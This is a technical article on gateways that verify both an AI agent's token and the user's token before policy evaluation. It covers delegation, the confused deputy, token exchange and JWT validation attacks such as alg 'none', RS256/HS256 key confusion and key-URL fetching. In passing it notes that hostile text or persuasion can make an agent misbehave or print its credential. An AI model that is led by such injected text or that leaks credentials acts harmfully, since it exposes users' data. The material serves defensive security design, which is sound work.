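# Separate agent and user tokens for AI agents: how a gateway should check both before policy evaluation

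## Agents, users and the tokens that identify them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through other software, for example by searching a mailbox, querying a database or filling in a form. It does much of this work for a particular person, with that person's data. The service that holds the data receives a request from a program on behalf of someone who may not be present, so it has reason to identify both. Each can have a credential. A *user assertion* names the person. It is a signed token, a short piece of text from an authority that the service trusts. An *agent credential*, which may be a token or a certificate, proves which agent is making the request.

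For example, Alice's employer keeps its expense reports in an online service, and she asks an expenses agent to read her March reports. The agent sends its request to a gateway, https://gateway.example.com, which is a server that checks agents' requests and forwards the permitted ones. User tokens come from https://login.example.com, where Alice signs in, and agent tokens come from a different authority, https://agents.example.net.

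### Which program is calling, and for whom?

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats verifying that an agent is the software it claims to be as a separate problem from authenticating the user and recording which permissions she meant to delegate. The second problem is harder with agents than with ordinary applications. When Alice clicks a "show March" button, the click clearly records what she wanted, but an agent may have to infer the extent of its permission from a loosely worded sentence, a scanned invoice or a forwarded email thread. Because the agent can infer wrongly, it is useful to know that a request came through an agent rather than directly from Alice.

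Suppose the agent sends only Alice's token. The service recognizes Alice, applies her permissions and returns the March reports. The log entry is the same as if Alice had opened the reports in her browser. If the agent then reads several hundred more overnight, an investigator cannot tell from the log whether Alice or the software did it. The gateway cannot treat the agent differently from Alice either. She is allowed to delete reports and approve her team's, while the agent only needs to read, but a rule about "alice" covers them both. An administrator who wants to block a faulty agent has to block Alice too.

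This arrangement is usually called impersonation. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define it in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* as the case where one party has another's rights within some context and nobody receiving the token can tell the two apart. (OAuth is a family of standards that let people give one program access to their data in another, and token exchange is its procedure for trading tokens for a new one.) Under delegation, by contrast, the agent keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that it acts as Alice's representative with some of her rights. Some defend impersonation because an issuer can limit an impersonation token to certain actions, a few minutes or a single use. A read-only token would stop the expenses agent from deleting anything, but only Alice's name would appear in the log. South recommends replacing impersonation with delegation for agents generally.

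If the agent sends only its own token, the service can identify the expenses agent but has no verified information about Alice, so it cannot apply her permissions. In practice, the operator gives the agent an account that can read every employee's reports and trusts it to request the right ones. The agent could add Alice's name to the request, but the name would be unsigned, and an agent that misread its instructions could write Bob's name instead.

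Some jobs should run under the agent's identity alone. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a gateway in production use and gives the example of a server for Office 365 mail and calendars. A nightly job that compiles a team's calendar digest has no human user. It runs under a service account, which belongs to a program, and must not be able to impersonate any employee. When an employee asks an assistant to summarize her unread mail, however, the call must reach only her mailbox. Alice's request is of this second kind.

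*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 21.9% of organizations treat agents as independent identities and 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed secret strings that a program sends with each request. These figures are second-hand and deserve some caution. If they are even roughly right, many services receive requests from which they can identify neither the agent nor the user, because all programs that share a key look the same.

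### The confused deputy

Programs with broad rights of their own caused trouble long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler the right to write files in its home directory so that it could save statistics about its own use. The billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had the right to write there, and the billing information was lost.

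The code that wrote the debugging file was correct when it was written. Hardy argues that it became wrong when the compiler gained a second source of authority. The compiler then had both the user's rights and its own, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between the two, but this soon proved inadequate because some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it, so whoever names the file must also supply the right to use it.

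An expenses agent whose account can read everyone's reports is in the same position as the compiler. A junior employee asks it for the finance director's March reports. The employee isn't allowed to open them, but the agent's account is, and the service behind the agent cannot detect that the request came from someone without access. People now use "confused deputy" for any program tricked into using its own authority for a caller who lacks it.

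### Inside a token

Both credentials in Alice's request can have the same format, the JSON Web Token or JWT. As Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, define it, a JWT is a set of claims about a subject, packed into a string that is safe to put in a web request. A signed one has three parts with periods between them. Each part is in base64url, an encoding that turns arbitrary bytes into letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. Alice's user assertion begins like this, with the second and third parts cut short:

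```
eyJ0eXAiOiJhdCtqd3QiLCJhbGciOiJSUzI1NiIsImtpZCI6ImsxIn0
.eyJpc3MiOiJodHRw...
.(signature)
```

Decoding the first part gives the header, and decoding the second gives the claims. The layout here follows Bertocci (2021), in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*:

```
Header:
{"typ":"at+jwt","alg":"RS256","kid":"k1"}

Claims:
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "alice",
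  "aud": "https://gateway.example.com",
  "exp": 1775121000,
  "iat": 1775120400,
  "jti": "7f3a91",
  "client_id": "expenses-agent"
}
```

In the header, `typ` marks the token as an access token, `alg` gives the signature algorithm, and `kid` identifies which of the issuer's keys signed it. Among the claims, `iss` identifies the issuer, which created and signed the token. The subject, `sub`, is the party the claims describe, here Alice. The audience, `aud`, is the recipient for which the issuer made the token, and a server not identified there must reject it. The `exp` claim gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 09:10 UTC on April 2, 2026, ten minutes after the issue time in `iat`. The `jti` claim is the token's serial number, and `client_id` identifies the program that obtained the token.

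Base64url encoding uses no key, so anyone who gets hold of the token can read it, and anyone can write a similar one with "bob" in place of "alice". But a forger cannot produce a valid third part, the signature, which the issuer computes from the first two parts with a private key. The gateway checks the signature with the matching public key, which the issuer publishes, and the check fails if even one letter of the claims has changed. The JWT standard also allows unsigned tokens, with `alg` set to "none" and an empty third part, but Jones and colleagues warn against basing a trust decision on contents that lack cryptographic protection. Bertocci forbids unsigned access tokens.

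The agent's own token has the same layout, with https://agents.example.net as `iss`, "expenses-agent" as `sub` and the gateway again as `aud`. So `sub` identifies a person in the user's token and a program in the agent's. This follows Bertocci's recommendation that `sub` should identify the user when a user took part in granting access, and the client application when none did.

The name "expenses-agent" refers to an agent, which Otsuka and colleagues define as a configured deployment of a trained model with its instructions and permitted tools. They distinguish the agent from the model itself and from the workload, which is the particular process running on a particular machine. One agent may run as thousands of workloads at once. The gateway can identify which agent is calling, but no credential for the model, agent or workload guarantees how the agent will behave, because hostile text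 in a document can change what an agent does without changing its credentials.

### Who a token is for, and who can use it

Alice's sign-in may produce a second token, called an ID token, that looks very much like the first. Under OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth, the login server gives this token to the client application. *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a token with claims about the user's authentication. It is intended for the application that Alice signed in to, so its `aud` must include that application's identifier, here "expenses-agent". An access token is intended for the service that the application wants to call. Both tokens can come from the same issuer, with the same `sub` and a signature from the same key, which is why Bertocci requires the distinct `typ` value in the header. If an agent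 sends Alice's ID token to the gateway, it is sending evidence that she logged in, not permission to use a service.

The agent should present its own credential even if the `client_id` claim in Alice's access token already contains "expenses-agent", because the claim records who obtained the token, and somebody else may be sending it. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who has them can use (Jones and Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*). If Alice's token ends up in a debugging log at 09:02, anyone who reads the log can use the token to read her expense reports until 09:10, and the claim will still name the expenses agent.

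A key-bound token closes this gap by requiring proof of possession, which is evidence that the sender holds a particular private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, specifies one way to do this. According to the Spring framework's documentation, *OAuth 2.0 DPoP-bound Access Tokens*, the authorization server ties the access token to a public key when it issues the token, and the client must prove that it has the corresponding private key whenever it uses the token. The proof is a small JWT that the client creates and sends in a header next to the access token. A thief who copies the access token from a log cannot make new proofs without the private key.

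### The gateway, the policy engine and MCP

Everything so far concerns authentication, which means becoming confident enough that a party is who it claims to be. Authorization is deciding what that party may do. A gateway can be certain that it is dealing with Alice and the expenses agent and still refuse to let the agent approve a report. On the web, a missing or invalid token gets a 401 status code, while a caller who lacks the required permissions gets a 403.

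The gateway does this work so that each service does not have to. At the company Kumar and colleagues describe, each team that built a server for agents had set up access in its own way. Some servers had no authentication, others used a single key for all callers, and a few had full OAuth. To find out which user had called which tool on a given day, someone had to piece together incompatible logs. When an employee left, someone had to contact every team to withdraw access. The company put one gateway in front of all the servers to authenticate callers, keep a common log and forward requests. The servers only have to verify the tokens that the gateway issues.

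A separate component, the policy engine, can decide whether to allow a request by comparing the verified identities and the requested action with the organization's rules. One rule might let the expenses agent read reports but never approve them; another might let employees read their own reports. Alice's request passes both. A request from the same agent to read Bob's reports on Alice's behalf passes the first rule but fails the second, and the engine can detect this only if it has both the agent's and the user's names. The engine usually receives the gateway's results without the signatures, so it cannot verify the names itself and can give the wrong answer if "alice" is forged, even when its rules are correct.

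Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open standard for connecting AI applications to files, databases and other software. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that developers put data or functions behind an MCP server, and AI applications connect to it as MCP clients. The functions are called tools, and "list expense reports for a month" could be one. South recounts that the first version of the protocol had no authentication. Authorization is still optional in the July 2026 revision. For servers that adopt it over HTTP, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says that the client must send an access token in the `Authorization` header of every request, and the server must check that the token was issued for that server and reject any that was not. The rules provide for one access token per request, so anyone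 who wants the gateway to receive an agent credential as well has to decide where to put it.

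## Choosing how to carry the two identities

The expenses agent can send its own token in a second header, along with Alice's token, and have the gateway check both. Or it can exchange both tokens at an OAuth authorization server, which issues access tokens, for a single token that identifies Alice and the agent together. Both designs follow the MCP rules because they put exactly one access token in the `Authorization` header.

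### Two tokens side by side

TrueFoundry, a company that sells gateway software for AI applications, uses the standard `Authorization` header for the user's token and a header of its own, `x-tfy-agent-authorization`, for the agent's. With those headers, Alice's request looks like this:

```
GET /reports?month=2026-03 HTTP/1.1
Host: gateway.example.com
Authorization: Bearer (Alice's token)
x-tfy-agent-authorization: (the agent's token)
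```

Alice's token contains the claims shown earlier. The main claims in the agent's token are:

```
{
  "iss": "https://agents.example.net",
  "sub": "expenses-agent",
  "aud": "https://gateway.example.com",
  "exp": 1775124000
}
```

The gateway verifies each signature with the public keys of that token's issuer. It can download both sets of keys ahead of time, so neither check needs a network call while Alice waits. In TrueFoundry's product, either TrueFoundry or the customer's identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra, can issue the agent's token, and each agent can use a different issuer.

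Two valid signatures establish that Alice signed in and that the expenses agent is genuine, but not that the agent may work for Alice, because its token would look the same if it were working for Bob. The gateway has to check that in its own records. TrueFoundry keeps a list of collaborators for each agent, and the agent can act only for people, teams or services with the Agent Access role on that list. If Alice lacks the role, the gateway rejects the agent's request even though she could open the same reports herself. Separately, an administrator has to give the agent permission to use the expense service.

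This design is easy to add to a working system. Alice's token stays where it was, and the agent's header is optional, so the gateway treats a request without it as an ordinary user request. The gateway still calls the expense service with the credential the service already expects, such as an OAuth token, a shared API key or Alice's own token passed through. However, that call may not show that an agent was involved, in which case the only record is in the gateway's log.

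The agent has to hold two bearer tokens. TrueFoundry warns developers to keep the agent's token out of anything the model can read back, because someone who persuades the agent to print it can impersonate the agent. The custom header also needs care in logs, because software that redacts `Authorization` by default may store an unfamiliar header in full.

### One token from an authorization server

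In an exchange, the agent presents the same two identities to an authorization server and gets a new token for the gateway. Suppose Alice's employer uses https://login.example.com as its authorization server. The agent first needs input tokens with a different audience. In Jones and colleagues' delegation example in the token exchange standard, both input tokens have the authorization server as their `aud`, so Alice's token and the agent's would both have https://login.example.com. The gateway would reject either token, so the agent can't skip the exchange and send Alice's token directly.

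The agent then sends this request. (A real one would percent-encode the values and have no line breaks in the body.)

```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example.com
Authorization: Basic (the agent's client ID and secret)
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

scope=reports:read
&grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=(Alice's token)
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
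&actor_token=(the agent's token)
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
&audience=https://gateway.example.com
```

The `subject_token` identifies the person on whose behalf the agent is asking, and the `actor_token` identifies the party that will use the new token. Each token needs a type. login.example.com issued Alice's access token, so the type `access_token` is enough for the server to recognize it. The agent's token came from a different issuer, and the server needs to know its format to parse it, so its type is `jwt`.

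The `audience` is where the agent intends to use the new token, and the `scope` is what it wants to do there. An agent can request several of each at once, but the request then covers every scope at every audience. If the expenses agent requested `reports:read` and `payslips:read` for both the gateway and a payroll service in one request, it would also be asking to read payslips through the gateway. The server can refuse an overly broad list of audiences with an `invalid_target` error. Requesting one audience at a time is simpler.

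The `Authorization` line in this request authenticates the agent as a client of the login server. The standard lets a deployment omit this authentication, but Jones and colleagues point out that anyone who steals a token could then exchange it for others.

On receiving the request, the server must validate both tokens, and it returns an `invalid_request` error if either one fails. It also applies its own policy on whether this agent may act for Alice, for which a claim called `may_act` in her token can help. It then decides what kind of token to issue. The standard doesn't oblige it to include both identities, and when a client sends a `subject_token` alone, the standard's example produces an impersonation token that identifies only the user. An agent's developer should therefore look at what comes back. For Alice, the response contains a new access token and describes it as a bearer token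 that is valid for 300 seconds. The new token contains these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "https://gateway.example.com",
  "iat": 1775120460,
  "exp": 1775120760,
  "scope": "reports:read",
  "client_id": "expenses-agent",
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://agents.example.net",
    "sub": "expenses-agent"
  }
}
```

The agent sends this token to the gateway in the `Authorization` header, with no second header. The `sub` claim comes from the subject token and the actor claim, `act`, from the actor token. The `act` object has its own `iss` because another issuer might also have an agent called "expenses-agent". It has no `aud` or `exp` because the claims inside `act` only identify the agent. The top-level `exp` sets the expiry time of the whole token.

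Suppose the expenses agent now passes part of the job to a receipts agent, which performs an exchange of its own. The server can record the history by putting one `act` inside another:

```
"sub": "alice",
"act": {
  "sub": "receipts-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "expenses-agent" }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, here the receipts agent. Jones and colleagues require the token's recipient to base access decisions only on the top-level claims and this current actor. Earlier actors are informational. A rule that lets the expenses agent read reports must not allow this request, because the expenses agent is no longer the caller. A gateway that follows the standard also can't refuse a request because an agent it distrusts handled the job earlier. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well but lacks a way to chain several.

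### Trust, delay and revocation

With an exchanged token, the gateway checks one signature against one issuer's keys. It never receives the agent's own token, so it can't determine whether login.example.com verified that token. The exchange moves the check of the two credentials from the gateway to the authorization server.

For example, the server might verify Alice's token but copy the agent's name from the actor token without checking that token's signature. Any client of the server that had obtained Alice's token could then forge an actor token naming "expenses-agent" and receive a correctly signed token from the server. The gateway would accept this token because its signature and format would be valid.

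The standard leaves room for such mistakes. It requires "appropriate validation procedures" for each type of token but treats what makes a particular token valid as out of scope. Authlete's *RFC 8693 OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an article from a maker of authorization server software, likewise describes the specification as very flexible and missing details that a secure exchange needs. So anyone judging a gateway that relies on exchanged tokens also has to examine the authorization server, including which agent issuers it accepts, which audience it requires in the input tokens and how it decides which agents may act for which users.

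When the tokens arrive side by side, the gateway is responsible for all of this. An organization with ten gateways then has ten places where the check can go wrong, compared with one if it uses an exchange. But with an exchange, a single authorization server can issue a token for any pair of user and agent, so somebody who stole its signing key could forge a token for Alice and the expenses agent together. With separate tokens, the same thief could forge Alice's token but would still need one from agents.example.net to pass as the agent.

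The exchange also delays the agent's first request by one round trip to the authorization server, and adds another round trip each time the token expires. In between, the agent can reuse the token for the same user and audience. If 1,000 employees are using the expenses agent at once and tokens last five minutes, the server handles up to 1,000 exchanges every five minutes, or a little over three per second. That is a light load for most servers, but it rises if the agent calls several services with separate audiences or if tokens last only one minute, as in one of the standard's examples. The agent also depends on the authorization server being available. If the server goes down at 09:05, Alice's agent stops working when its token expires at 09:06, whereas a gateway that verifies two tokens with stored keys can continue until one of them expires.

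A long job may outlast the agent's access token. Clients usually renew access tokens with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential, but Jones and colleagues say that a server will typically not issue one after an exchange. Auth0, a company that runs sign-in and authorization services for other companies' applications, doesn't support refresh tokens for its version of the exchange. Without a refresh token, the agent has to repeat the exchange, which requires a user token that is still valid. Alice's user token lasts ten minutes, so a half-hour job needs a way to get a new one.

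Revocation, which means canceling a credential before it expires, is harder after an exchange. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old tokens and the new one. If an administrator revokes Alice's original token at 09:03, the exchanged token still works until 09:06 unless the authorization server has a way to pass the revocation on. The new token can also expire later than the old ones, as in the standard's delegation example, where it expires 59 minutes after both input tokens. An authorization server can avoid this by setting the new token to expire no later than either input, and short lifetimes limit the damage either way.

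A gateway that receives both original tokens with every request is in a better position because it can check the status of each. It can refuse the expenses agent for everyone while Alice continues to work in her browser, or refuse Alice while the agent serves other people. TrueFoundry ties the agent's identity to its registration, so deleting the agent also removes the identity. But revocation takes effect immediately only if the gateway looks up the current status. A gateway that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a revoked token until it expires, whichever design it uses. The usual remedy is token introspection, in which the gateway asks the issuer whether a token is still active. If the gateway does this on every request, the added network calls cancel the main speed advantage of sending two tokens.

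Sending two tokens side by side suits an organization that controls its gateway but can't change its login server, or whose agent issuer and login server have no relationship. It also suits a team that wants to add agent identity gradually to integrations that already work. An exchange is better when several services need both identities, because each service can verify one token without being set up for agents.example.net. It is also better when the authorization server already records which agents each user has approved.

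A gateway can also combine the designs. The standard allows a server that has received an access token to exchange it for one that suits the next service. The gateway could accept two tokens from the expenses agent, check them itself and exchange them for a single token addressed to the expense service. The gateway has to make the extra network call, but the service receives both identities and the agent doesn't have to handle the authorization server's exchange rules. This is probably the most robust arrangement for an organization whose authorization server supports such exchanges, because the gateway and the authorization server each check both credentials.

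### Where the user and the agent appear in a token

A gateway that receives a single token has to determine which claim identifies the user and which identifies the agent. Under the token exchange standard, the user is in `sub` and the agent is in `act`. In practice, layouts vary by issuer, and Auth0 alone uses several, depending on the grant type (the OAuth procedure the client used to obtain the token).

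| Issuer and situation | `sub` | `act` |
|---|---|---|
| Auth0, the agent authenticates as itself with no user (client credentials) | the agent | none |
| Auth0, the user signs in through the agent | the user | the agent |
| Auth0, the agent exchanges a user's token (on-behalf-of) | the user | the agent, with the original client nested inside |
| dual-auth library with Keycloak | the agent | the user |

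The first row matches the general OAuth convention that a program acting alone is its own subject. However, a gateway that treats every `sub` as a person will try to apply an employee's permissions to a program. In the second row, the agent appears in `act` although no exchange took place, so an `act` claim doesn't prove that anyone presented a separate agent token. In the third row, the nested entry is the application that started the process, such as the browser app where Alice signed in. A gateway that looked for the agent in the innermost `act` would find that application instead.

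The last row reverses the standard's meaning. The open-source dual-auth library (kahalewai/dual-auth on GitHub, according to the Ecosyste.ms software index) implements part of the AGBAC specification, whose central rule is that a request may proceed only if both the agent and the human are authorized. In the project's setup for Keycloak, an open-source identity server, the agent signs a statement that names the agent as the subject and puts the human in `act`. Keycloak validates the statement, checks that an administrator has approved both parties and issues a token with the same layout.

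This layout has some logic, since the agent is the party that authenticates and so becomes the subject, as in Auth0's client credentials tokens. But a gateway that follows the token exchange standard would interpret the result as Alice acting for the expenses agent. It would apply the permissions of the agent's service account instead of Alice's, so if that account can read everyone's reports, Alice can too. The user's name also comes from a statement that the agent signed, whereas in the exchange described earlier it comes from a token that the login server signed. Keycloak can confirm that Alice is an approved user, but that alone doesn't show that she made the request.

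McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes one layout for everyone. This is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes the OAuth standards. Under the draft, `sub` always identifies the party whose authority the agent is using, and the outermost `act` identifies the party making the request. The `act` object must contain both `iss` and `sub`, and receivers must treat the two together as the agent's identifier. The draft also recommends a claim called `sub_profile`, which gives the kind of party. Alice's exchanged token would then include:

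```
"sub": "alice",
"sub_profile": "user",
"act": {
  "iss": "https://agents.example.net",
  "sub": "expenses-agent",
  "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
}
```

The need for `sub_profile` is clearer when identifiers are opaque. In a blog post about the proposal, McGuinness shows an access token whose `sub` is 248289761001. He points out that the service receiving it can't tell whether the number belongs to a user, a program or an agent. If the `act` object has no `sub_profile`, the draft forbids the service from guessing the actor's type, and a service whose rules depend on the type should apply the stricter rule for unknown parties.

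The draft also rules out using `client_id` as the agent's identity. A `client_id` identifies a single agent only if each agent has its own registration with the authorization server. If an agent platform registers once and runs many agents, its expenses, travel and calendar agents all have the same `client_id`. A service that doesn't check `act` can't distinguish Alice's exchanged token from one she uses herself, so the agent can do whatever she may do within the token's scope. McGuinness would prohibit any service that accepts the token as a delegated one from ignoring `act`. If the service's own rules forbid this agent to act for this user, it should return a 403 status with a new error code, `actor_unauthorized`.

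The draft is somewhat looser than the token exchange standard about earlier actors. It bases ordinary decisions on the user and the current actor, but lets an organization also consider nested actors under its own policy. It warns that the token's signature shows only that the latest issuer asserted those entries. The draft doesn't specify which agents may act for which users, so two services could follow it exactly and still give opposite answers to Alice's request.

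According to the draft's status page, version 00 dates from April 30, 2026, and is an individual submission that no working group has adopted. It expired on November 1, 2026, and no later version seems to have replaced it. McGuinness published a companion draft in July in which each agent in a chain signs its own step. Auth0 has adopted `sub_profile` and a similar claim for clients, but each receiving service has to opt in to get them. The `act` object that Auth0 describes for an ordinary login contains `sub` and `sub_profile` but not the `iss` that the draft requires.

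For now, a gateway shouldn't assume that `sub` and `act` mean the same thing for every issuer. Its configuration should specify which claim identifies the user and which identifies the agent for each issuer and each kind of token it accepts. The gateway should reject any token that fits none of the configured layouts. For tokens that login.example.com issues through an exchange, `sub` identifies the user, and `act.iss` and `act.sub` together identify the agent. If such a token has no `act` claim, the gateway should not use `client_id` to identify the agent instead.

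## Checking each token's issuer, audience and subject

The gateway has to verify every token it receives, whether that is two separate tokens or one exchanged token, before it uses any name inside. The steps are the same for agent and user tokens, but the settings differ. Most of the steps come from RFC 8725, a guide to using JWTs safely that the IETF published in February 2020. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, draft of August 21, 2026) revises that guide, keeping its advice and adding attacks discovered since. The draft also turns some recommendations into requirements, so a new gateway should probably follow it already.

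### One procedure for both tokens

In simplified Python, the gateway's settings and the procedure could look like this:

```
USER_ISSUERS = {
    "https://login.example.com": {
        "keys_url": "https://login.example.com/jwks.json",
        "alg": "RS256",
        "typ": "at+jwt",
        "subject_ok": is_active_employee,
    },
}
AGENT_ISSUERS = {
    "https://agents.example.net": {
        "keys_url": "https://agents.example.net/jwks.json",
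        "alg": "RS256",
        "typ": "at+jwt",
        "subject_ok": is_registered_agent,
    },
}

def verify(token, issuers):
    header, unverified = decode(token)       # proves nothing yet
    issuer = unverified["iss"]
    rule = issuers.get(issuer)               # the gateway's own list
    require(rule is not None)
    require(header["alg"] == rule["alg"])
    key = find_key(rule["keys_url"], header["kid"])
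    claims = check_signature(token, key, rule["alg"])
    require(header["typ"] == rule["typ"])
    require(claims["iss"] == issuer)
    require("https://gateway.example.com" in as_list(claims["aud"]))
    require(claims["exp"] + 60 > now())
    require(claims.get("nbf", 0) - 60 <= now())
    require(rule["subject_ok"](claims))
    return claims
```

The gateway calls `verify` on Alice's token with `USER_ISSUERS` and on the agent's token with `AGENT_ISSUERS`. If any `require` fails, the gateway refuses the request with a 401 status. Developers shouldn't write the cryptographic parts themselves, because a maintained JWT library can do most of this work. They do have to read the library's settings carefully, because most libraries check the issuer and audience only when configured to, according to Anthropic's *Identity token reference*.

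### Using the issuer before the signature check

The function reads `iss` before the gateway has verified the token, because the gateway needs to know the claimed issuer to choose a key. The lookup is safe because it only selects an entry from the gateway's own list. Suppose an attacker writes a token for "alice" and signs it with his own key. If he sets `iss` to https://login.example.com, the gateway uses the real login server's key and the signature check fails. If he sets it to https://evil.example, the gateway finds no entry and stops without contacting anyone.

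A gateway is vulnerable if it uses information from an unverified token to locate the key for checking that token. Login servers usually publish a metadata document at a standard address under their issuer URL, and the document contains the location of their keys. If a gateway built that address from whatever `iss` it received, it would download the attacker's keys from https://evil.example and find his signature valid. The optional `jku` and `x5u` headers create the same risk more directly because each contains a URL for a key or certificate.

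Fetching a URL that a stranger chose is risky even if the signature check later fails, since the gateway can often reach internal servers that the stranger can't. Sheffer and colleagues give the example of an attacker's domain name that resolves to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, so the server that follows the URL requests content from its own machine. They recommend matching such URLs against a list of permitted locations. A gateway with a fixed set of issuers can ignore both headers. It still needs `kid` to choose among an issuer's keys, but it should treat that value as untrusted input too. If the gateway pastes `kid` into a database query, an attacker can use it to inject SQL commands.

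Sheffer and colleagues also require the recipient to reject a token if the key that verifies it doesn't belong to the issuer in `iss`. This is easy to get wrong in a gateway with two issuers. Suppose a developer loads both sets of keys into one table, indexed by `kid`. Anyone with the signing key of agents.example.net could then sign a token with https://login.example.com as `iss` and "alice" as `sub`, and the gateway would find the key in its table and accept the token. A thief would need only one issuer's key to forge both identities, which would remove the main security advantage of sending two tokens.

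Issuers replace their signing keys from time to time, so when a token has an unfamiliar `kid`, the gateway should download that issuer's keys again before rejecting the token. An attacker can trigger thousands of downloads by sending tokens with invented `kid` values, so it is sensible to limit downloads to, say, one per issuer per minute.

The issuer has to match exactly. A test for whether `iss` begins with "https://login.example.com" would also accept "https://login.example.com.evil.example". The match should also be case-sensitive. Microsoft Entra used to ignore case when comparing the issuer, subject and audience of an outside provider's token with the values an administrator had entered. Microsoft's *What's new for authentication?* announces a switch to case-sensitive matching in September 2024, at first only for newly created applications and identities. Under the new rule, a subject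 that begins `repo:contoso/contoso-org` doesn't match a setting that begins `repo:Contoso/Contoso-Org`.

### Algorithm, signature and type

Whoever makes a token also writes its `alg` value, so a gateway that uses that value to choose how to check the signature gives the choice to an attacker. The simplest attack is to set `alg` to "none" and leave the signature empty, and some libraries have accepted such tokens. Some applications blocked "none" with a case-sensitive check but ignored case when reading algorithm names, so an attacker could use "noNE" instead. A list of permitted algorithms avoids this problem because developers don't have to anticipate every bad value. The revised guide forbids libraries to accept unsigned tokens unless the calling application explicitly allows them.

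A subtler attack exploits the difference between two kinds of signature. RS256 signs with a private key and checks with a public one, while HS256 uses the same secret for both. The attacker downloads the login server's public key, writes a token for "alice" with `alg` set to HS256, and computes the signature with the public key as the secret. A library that trusts the header's `alg` value then runs the HS256 check with the key it has, which is the public key. The signature matches, so the library accepts the forged token. The function above stops this attack because it accepts only RS256 from login.example.com. Sheffer and colleagues also require that each key be used with exactly one algorithm.

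A gateway should not accept HS256 from any outside issuer. HS256 uses the same secret to create and check a signature, so every gateway that could verify Alice's token could also forge one. If the secret were a memorable password, a thief with a single token could guess the secret offline.

Some JWTs are encrypted, and a few libraries have treated successful decryption as proof of a valid signature. Anyone with the recipient's public encryption key can encrypt a token, so decryption alone doesn't establish who wrote it. The gateway in this example needs only signed tokens, so it can reject encrypted ones outright. This also protects it from two attacks that the revision newly describes: a small encrypted token that expands enormously when the recipient decompresses it, and a token whose header specifies an unreasonable number of hash computations.

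The revision also covers tokens in the wrong format. The general signature standard behind JWTs has a second layout, a JSON object, that JWTs aren't allowed to use. If a library verifies the JSON version but the application extracts the claims by splitting the text at its periods, the application can read claims that the signature never covered. To prevent this, the gateway should reject any token with characters other than letters, digits, hyphens, underscores and periods. It should also take its claims from the library's verified output, as `verify` does, rather than decode the token a second time.

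A valid signature doesn't establish what kind of token the gateway has, since the login server may use one key to sign access tokens, ID tokens and logout notices. Sheffer and colleagues require mutually exclusive rules when one issuer makes several kinds, so that a token of one kind always fails the checks for another. The simplest rule checks the `typ` header. A gateway should treat `application/at+jwt` and the shorter `at+jwt` as the same value. The value `JWT`, which many older issuers use, doesn't distinguish one kind of token from another.

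If an issuer can't supply a useful `typ`, the gateway can rely on different audiences, required claims or signing keys. An organization adding types gradually can start by rejecting tokens whose `typ` is present but wrong. This doesn't break older tokens that have no `typ`.

### Audience, times and subject

The audience check stops a token's recipient from using it at another service. Suppose an attacker breaks into a payroll service that Alice also uses, finds an unexpired token for her from login.example.com with a valid signature and the right type, and sends it to the gateway. Only `aud` shows that the login server issued the token for payroll. If an issuer serves more than one recipient, the gateway must also reject a token that has no `aud`.

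The `aud` claim can be a single string or a list of strings. In Python, the expression `"https://gateway.example.com" in aud` looks for an exact entry when `aud` is a list, but for matching text anywhere inside when `aud` is a string, so "https://gateway.example.com.evil.example" would pass. To avoid this, the `as_list` step in the function first turns a single string into a list. A good library's audience option does the same.

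The gateway compares `exp` and, if present, `nbf` ("not before") with its own clock. Clocks on different machines differ slightly, so the function allows 60 seconds either way. Alice's token expires at 09:10, but the gateway would accept it, or a stolen copy, until 09:11.

The gateway checks the subject last. Sheffer and colleagues require that `sub`, alone or together with the issuer, correspond to someone the application recognizes. The gateway should store the subject and issuer together, because "alice" at a contractor's login server may be a different person from "alice" at login.example.com.

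A user name can also match a program's client ID. A program that acts without a user usually has its own client ID in `sub`, so if login.example.com lets developers choose client IDs, somebody could register a program as "alice" and get a valid token with "alice" as its subject. The login server should prevent this by keeping user names and client IDs separate. As a second defense, `is_active_employee` can reject any token whose `sub` and `client_id` are equal. Alice's real token passes this check because its `sub` is "alice" and its `client_id` is "expenses-agent".

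### An agent token from a shared issuer

The running example assumes that agents.example.net issues tokens for one company's agents. Commercial agent platforms often serve thousands of companies from a single issuer, and then the subject check becomes essential. Claude Tag, an Anthropic product in public beta, is a good example. It gives a company a separate Claude agent for each Slack channel. When an agent calls a system that the company has connected, it proves its identity with a JWT instead of a stored password. With shortened, made-up IDs, the main claims are:

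```
{
  "iss": "https://identity.anthropic.com/agents",
  "sub": "wimse://identity.anthropic.com/org/org_A1/agent/cagt_7",
  "aud": ["https://gateway.example.com"],
  "iat": 1775120400,
  "nbf": 1775120385,
  "exp": 1775121000,
  "jti": "MX4KT2",
  "tenant": "org_A1",
  "agent_id": "cagt_7"
}
```

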